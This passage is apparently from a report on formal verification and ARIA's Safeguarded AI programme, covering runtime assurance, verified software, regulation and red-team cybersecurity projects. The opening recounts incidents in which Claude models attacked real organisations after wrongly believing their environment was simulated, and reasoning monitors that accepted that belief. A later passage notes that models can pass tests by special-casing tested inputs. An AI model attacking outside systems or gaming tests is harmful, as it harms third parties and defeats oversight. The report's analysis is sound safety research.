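The false statement was one cause of the incidents. Another, Anthropic later found, was that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed one of the incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A language model that judges an agent can therefore adopt the agent's false assumptions.

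Engineers could instead measure isolation by having the test machine try to reach an outside address before each test and at intervals during it. They could also write a rule that makes the network pass on only connections to listed test machines. This would block attacks on outside machines even if the test environment was wrongly believed to be cut off from the internet.

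## How far the tools have come in practice

Engineers already rely on some of these tools for aircraft and security-critical software, but rarely for machines controlled by neural networks. The table compares the scale each tool has reached, where engineers have tried it, and whether it has outside testing, users or regulatory acceptance.

| Tool | Scale reached | Tried on | Outside evaluation | Regular use | Regulators |
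|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs of conventional software | Compiled code of 123 libraries | Real software, a helicopter | Attack teams | Yes | Accept them for aircraft software |
| Runtime checks with a backup controller | Fighter aircraft | Aircraft, robots, motors | Military flight tests | Yes, with human pilots | Industry practice exists for aircraft |
| Network verifiers | 138 million parameters | Benchmarks | Yearly competition | None known | No settled rules |
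| Certificates for neural controllers | Two dimensions with randomness, six without | Simulation | Competition, without randomness | None known | None known |
| Probabilistic shields | 10¹² game states | Simulation | Only in papers that propose successors | None known | None known |
| Formal rules for language-model agents | Customer-service and web tasks | Simulated tasks | None known | None known | None known |

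The scales are not directly comparable, since a trillion states of Pac-Man may be easier to handle than six continuous dimensions. How mature a tool is seems to depend mostly on how much it has to establish. A proof about a software library needs a model of the processor, which the manufacturer largely supplies. A runtime check needs a model of the machine and a reliable backup, but no proof about the main controller. A certificate for a neural controller needs a good world model and a proof that also covers the network.

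### Runtime assurance in aircraft

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. It has saved more than ten pilots. A pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or lose track of the ground while chasing a target. Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to pull up, the system rolls the wings level, climbs, and returns control to the pilot.

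This is the Simplex architecture with a human as the main controller. Unusually, its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying, so this one acts as late as it can and is not guaranteed to prevent every crash. Engineers gained confidence in it through simulation and flight tests rather than a formal proof of the whole system.

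Auto GCAS may not work as well with a learned controller as it has with pilots. A pilot who has just avoided hitting a hillside will normally climb away from it, whereas a faulty neural network might fly straight back. In the reservoir example, a backup controller with a small chance of failure was certain to fail eventually if a bad main controller kept regaining control.

The standards body ASTM sets out the same arrangement for aircraft makers in its practice F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended to other aircraft in 2021. The practice describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function, such as a neural network, with monitors, a switch and recovery functions that developers can assure by conventional means. It does not require a formal proof. A regulator may accept the practice as part of the case for approving an aircraft, but following it does not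 amount to approval.

Learned controllers have also flown a full-size fighter jet. In December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began testing AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023, the agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents had to stay within set flight limits, and safety pilots aboard the X-62A were ready to take over. According to DARPA, they never needed to during the dogfights.

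This was an impressive test of learned control, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. The programme made 21 flights up to September 2023. Even 21 flights without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The engineers also changed the software between flights, so the flights did not all test the same controller. The safety case relied on flight limits, human supervision and testing, and included no formal proof that bounded the probability of failure.

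*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review by Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), describes a collision-avoidance system that Cofer and colleagues flight-tested in 2022. A neural network helps choose the flight plan. A runtime monitor evaluates that plan and has its own safe planner as a backup, and a decision component picks a plan according to a table of safety rules. The engineers generated this component's code from a formal specification and proved each step of the generation correct. They also used an SMT solver to check the monitor's design against safety properties.

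These proofs cover the components around the network and did not require proving anything about the network itself. The system comes close to the runtime verification that Dalrymple proposed, but it is still a test system.

### Verified software under attack

Formal methods have a stronger record in keeping attackers out of a vehicle's software. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, led by Kathleen Fisher, who later became ARIA's chief executive. Engineers replaced critical software on vehicles, including a small drone and a full-size helicopter, with components whose security properties they had proved. DARPA then had professional attackers try to take the vehicles over.

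One of the components was seL4, a microkernel: the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In tests on the helicopter, attackers who already controlled a less critical part of its computer could not reach the flight controls from there. In the revised programme thesis, Ammann cites HACMS as proof that verified components can withstand sustained attack on real systems.

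The attack is better evidence than a test by the system's own developers because the attackers were looking for mistakes that the engineers had overlooked. But the helicopter's software was conventional, and the central property was isolation between programs. On the reservoir's computer, seL4 could stop an intruder in the billing software from sending commands to the pumps, but it would not stop the authorised controller from pumping cheaply at level 1.

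Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. ARIA puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. The actual figure would probably be higher, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than system size. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

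AI has changed this quickly. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write a program for each of 12,504 specifications and prove that the program met it. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% of those in Lean. A year later, Claude's proofs for 123 libraries were about 1,800 times as long as CompCert's. Machine-written proofs can be wordy, so length is a poor measure of difficulty, but nobody could have paid experts to write that much by hand.

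### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs for conventional software. Manufacturers follow a standard called DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 lets them replace some tests with proofs. But DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, which they cannot do for the trained weights of a neural network.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, points out that developers specify a machine-learning component through its training data. Regulators therefore have to consider how developers chose and collected the data, as well as how the program works. Other industries face the same problem, because established safety standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles predate the wide use of deep learning. The National Academies found that guidance had progressed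 but that regulators still needed new standards, rules and testing methods.

The *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), from the aerospace industry research consortium AVSI, covered the certification of machine learning. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration set out a roadmap that proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. The roadmap treats systems that finish learning before they enter service differently from those that continue to learn in use.

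The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) included formal methods among the ways to verify a trained model in its 2024 guidance, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. But the 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning, the usual way to train the controllers that Safeguarded AI is about, for later.

Regulators approve machine learning products without formal proofs. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, relying on performance data and comparisons with existing devices. This evidence suits a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a doctor to check, but it is less reassuring for a controller that acts by itself and must almost never fail, because testing for rare failures takes so many runs. At present, a learned controller is probably easiest to get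 approved if a conventional, verified component can override it.

### Two reviews of the research

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for studies published between January 2020 and June 2025. They started with 916 papers and kept 46 that applied formal methods directly to machine learning and reported experiments. Of the 46, 27 mainly analysed a network before deployment by bounding its outputs or using an SMT or integer-programming solver. Seven focused mainly on runtime verification, one on shields and one on barrier functions.

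Most of the networks were small or medium-sized. Many evaluations used narrow benchmarks, and the researchers had not confirmed the results in real conditions. Nearly all the methods verified a network after training, with little feedback into training. Newcomb and Ochoa also found that only seven papers explicitly discussed their limitations, and another six did so in part.

The review probably underestimates the amount of work on learned controllers. Newcomb and Ochoa excluded papers on cybersecurity and papers that never used the terms "formal verification" or "formal methods". Their 46 papers also omit the one in which Žikelić and colleagues reported the Nine Rooms experiment. The review's count of one paper on shields is therefore a poor measure of how much research on shields exists. Its finding that real-world tests are lacking is more reliable, because the work on certificates and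 shields that it missed also lacks them.

Based on the 2023 verification competition, the National Academies judged network verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, which interpret camera images and other sensor data. One of the challenges they named was VGG-16, the image classifier on which α,β-CROWN settled every problem in 2026. The gap has shrunk since 2023, but perception models have grown too.

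The National Academies also raise a problem that a bigger network verifier would not solve. Most benchmarks check whether small changes to an image's pixels can alter the network's answer. This is relevant to deliberate tampering, but snow or fog changes a whole scene in ways that are hard to express as limits on each pixel. One proposal is to train a generative model to produce such changes and then verify the network for everything that model can produce. The guarantee would cover realistic snow only as well as the generative model reproduces it, so that model would become part of the trusted base.

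The National Academies concluded that it was not feasible to scale up existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. This is consistent with the practice of checking an agent's tool calls instead of its weights.

They also called for benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, state how much harm each could involve, and test a system against many mixtures of scenarios. In the reservoir example, if strong pumping works 80% of the time in wet months and 70% in dry ones, a controller that always pumps strongly fails in 0.1% of wet-month runs and 1.4% of dry-month runs. If up to half of all runs might fall in dry months, the town should plan for an average failure rate of almost 0.8%, even if the test data come mostly from wet months.

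### The first application projects

ARIA intended Safeguarded AI to supply some of the missing practical evidence. In its original call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered to fund teams to prototype the gatekeeper workflow in particular industries. According to a public notice from ARIA the same year, teams would first find out what customers needed and turn this into specifications and simplified test problems. In a second phase, ARIA would look to develop AI systems tailored to those problems.

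ARIA budgeted £5.4m for around ten teams in the first phase, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI – Applications*. It chose nine, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. That is about £600,000 per team if ARIA spent the whole budget.

SAGEflex, an Oxford project, concerns Britain's electricity grid, which will soon have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Shifting when these devices use power could replace the output of several large power stations. Multi-agent reinforcement learning could let the devices make local decisions that work well together, but the Oxford team says a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting it.

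PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists a series of increasingly difficult test problems as the project's first objective. The team also planned safety specifications and software for comparing methods. These would be useful because researchers currently test shields on games and small control tasks. They would also show how far the methods are from handling millions of devices.

Another Oxford team planned to verify AI that automates business processes by building probabilistic models of the processes and checking them with PRISM, the model checker also used to confirm the results of the maze experiment on value functions. Business processes are a sensible choice because a company already defines many of their steps, so the world model may be easier to write than one for a road or a hospital.

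The start-up HASH led SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. The team then began working with industrial partners to build and test systems. Other teams in the first phase worked on automated driving and biopharmaceutical manufacturing.

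The SAILS interviews are a good way to find omissions in a proposed specification, but a supply chain model does not yet amount to a proof about a controller.

### The cancelled machine-learning strand

The application teams were supposed to use AI tools from another part of the programme. ARIA planned to give £18m, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation that would turn frontier AI into a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow. The funding call required the organisation to be based in Britain and to have excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity. According to ARIA, up to five teams received funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

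ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial development would soon provide many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to create. He also told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

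ARIA moved the £18m to the programme's software tools. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software proofs, since Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries appeared less than a year later without any ARIA machine-learning laboratory. The evidence is weaker for learned controllers. Companies that sell coding agents have an obvious reason to improve their models at proving things about code, but less reason to train controllers that suit a verifier or to work out how to certify systems with many dimensions. The cancelled organisation would have been responsible for that work, though it might have failed too.

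Dalrymple also expected ARIA's tools to influence AI development. ARIA plans to publish them as open source, so AI companies could use them to train models to write verified programs. A proof checker gives better feedback than a set of tests, because a model can sometimes pass tests by writing code that treats the tested cases specially. A proof covers every case, so the model could cheat only by exploiting an error in the checker or the specification.

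### Demonstrations that never took place

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the application projects in physical settings. It let the first-phase teams finish their work and considered extending a few of the best projects, but it did not issue the planned call for the larger demonstrations.

The reason had more to do with strategy than with technical results. The original plan was to show that people could get the economic benefits of powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than if everyone had access to a general-purpose chatbot. Successful demonstrations might have persuaded governments and companies to release the most powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The plan assumed that developers might keep high-risk models from becoming openly available, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. Ammann also judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers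 had become less likely.

The decision is therefore not evidence that certificates, shields or runtime verifiers had failed, but it removed the programme's main opportunity to find out whether they work together at a useful scale. In 2025, ARIA still planned to demonstrate the workflow in critical settings such as energy, transport and healthcare, as a proof of concept that others could repeat (ARIA, 2025). A demonstration would have required an AI-built controller, a checked bound on its probability of harm, and a real operator willing to use it. ARIA cancelled both the organisation that would have built the general workflow and the call that would have funded its deployment.

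The 2024 notice mentions other areas ARIA had in mind, including energy systems, infectious disease, climate and weather prediction, aircraft and spacecraft, and robots that work around people. The programme has not demonstrated the full gatekeeper workflow in any of them. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 still lists them all as possible applications, so ARIA has only postponed these ambitions.

The programme's theoretical work continued throughout, and ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including ones on supermartingale certificates, randomised systems and the mathematics of combining models. Their results include the completeness theorem for temporal-logic certificates and the method for combining Lyapunov functions. The theory is therefore well ahead of the applications, which is normal for a young field but leaves the original promise untested.

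### The 2026 thesis and the turn to cybersecurity

Ammann measures progress by scope and scale. Scope is the kinds of system that engineers can model and verify, from simple programs to systems with physical dynamics, randomness and learned components. Scale is how close a verified product comes to daily use, where people update it and attackers try to break it. The programme now aims first for scale in software, where scope is already adequate for many problems. Ammann still describes a later system in which engineers would certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

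A proof checker can reject a false proof, but Ammann also acknowledges in the thesis that how much untrusted AI helps people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. For example, a model that drafts specifications could leave out a requirement that its human reviewers also overlook. Ammann plans to keep reviewing whether frontier models are likely to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

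Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran some of their connections over dedicated wires, and moving these to the internet has exposed them to attack. A verified firewall could protect a town's water pumps from intruders, and engineers can test it much sooner than a new grid controller.

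In May 2026 ARIA announced £20m for cybersecurity projects. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue" teams, with about £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. An independent "red" team, with £2m to £3m, would attack everything they built. The work proceeds in cycles of eight weeks:

1. The blue teams build and verify a component for six weeks, against a declared specification and a description of the attacks it should withstand.
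2. The red team, which can watch the development and verification throughout, spends a week trying to break the component and documents the results.
3. The blue teams study the report for a week and agree on the next target with ARIA.

The red team is a valuable part of the design because attackers may find gaps in the specification or the trusted base that a proof checker cannot detect.

The red team's resources look modest. The longest projects last 15 months, enough for about eight cycles. With six blue teams, the red team would have roughly £40,000 to £60,000 for each attack, about a seventh of what a blue team spends in the same cycle. AI makes attacks cheaper, and the red team can prepare while it watches the blue teams work. Still, surviving one week of attacks is a much easier test for a component than surviving years of study by attackers.

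By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA says their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The original call also suggested securing the software that runs AI models and verifying the proof tools. Verified proof tools would help every other project, because they would shrink the trusted base, the set of components assumed to be correct, that all the proofs share.

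ARIA argues that defenders should eventually have the advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", where an attacker can only send data to a system. If a specification rules out every dangerous behaviour and a proof shows that the system meets it, the attacker has nothing to exploit. Pure cyber excludes deception of employees, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that it accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost. The incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations from a wrongly configured test environment show how much an error outside the verified code can matter.

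More projects may join the eight. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a further round of applications that closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due a month later. All the cybersecurity projects must finish by the end of November 2027, and the programme ends a month later. Ammann has left open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027, which would be the programme's last chance to return to physical systems.
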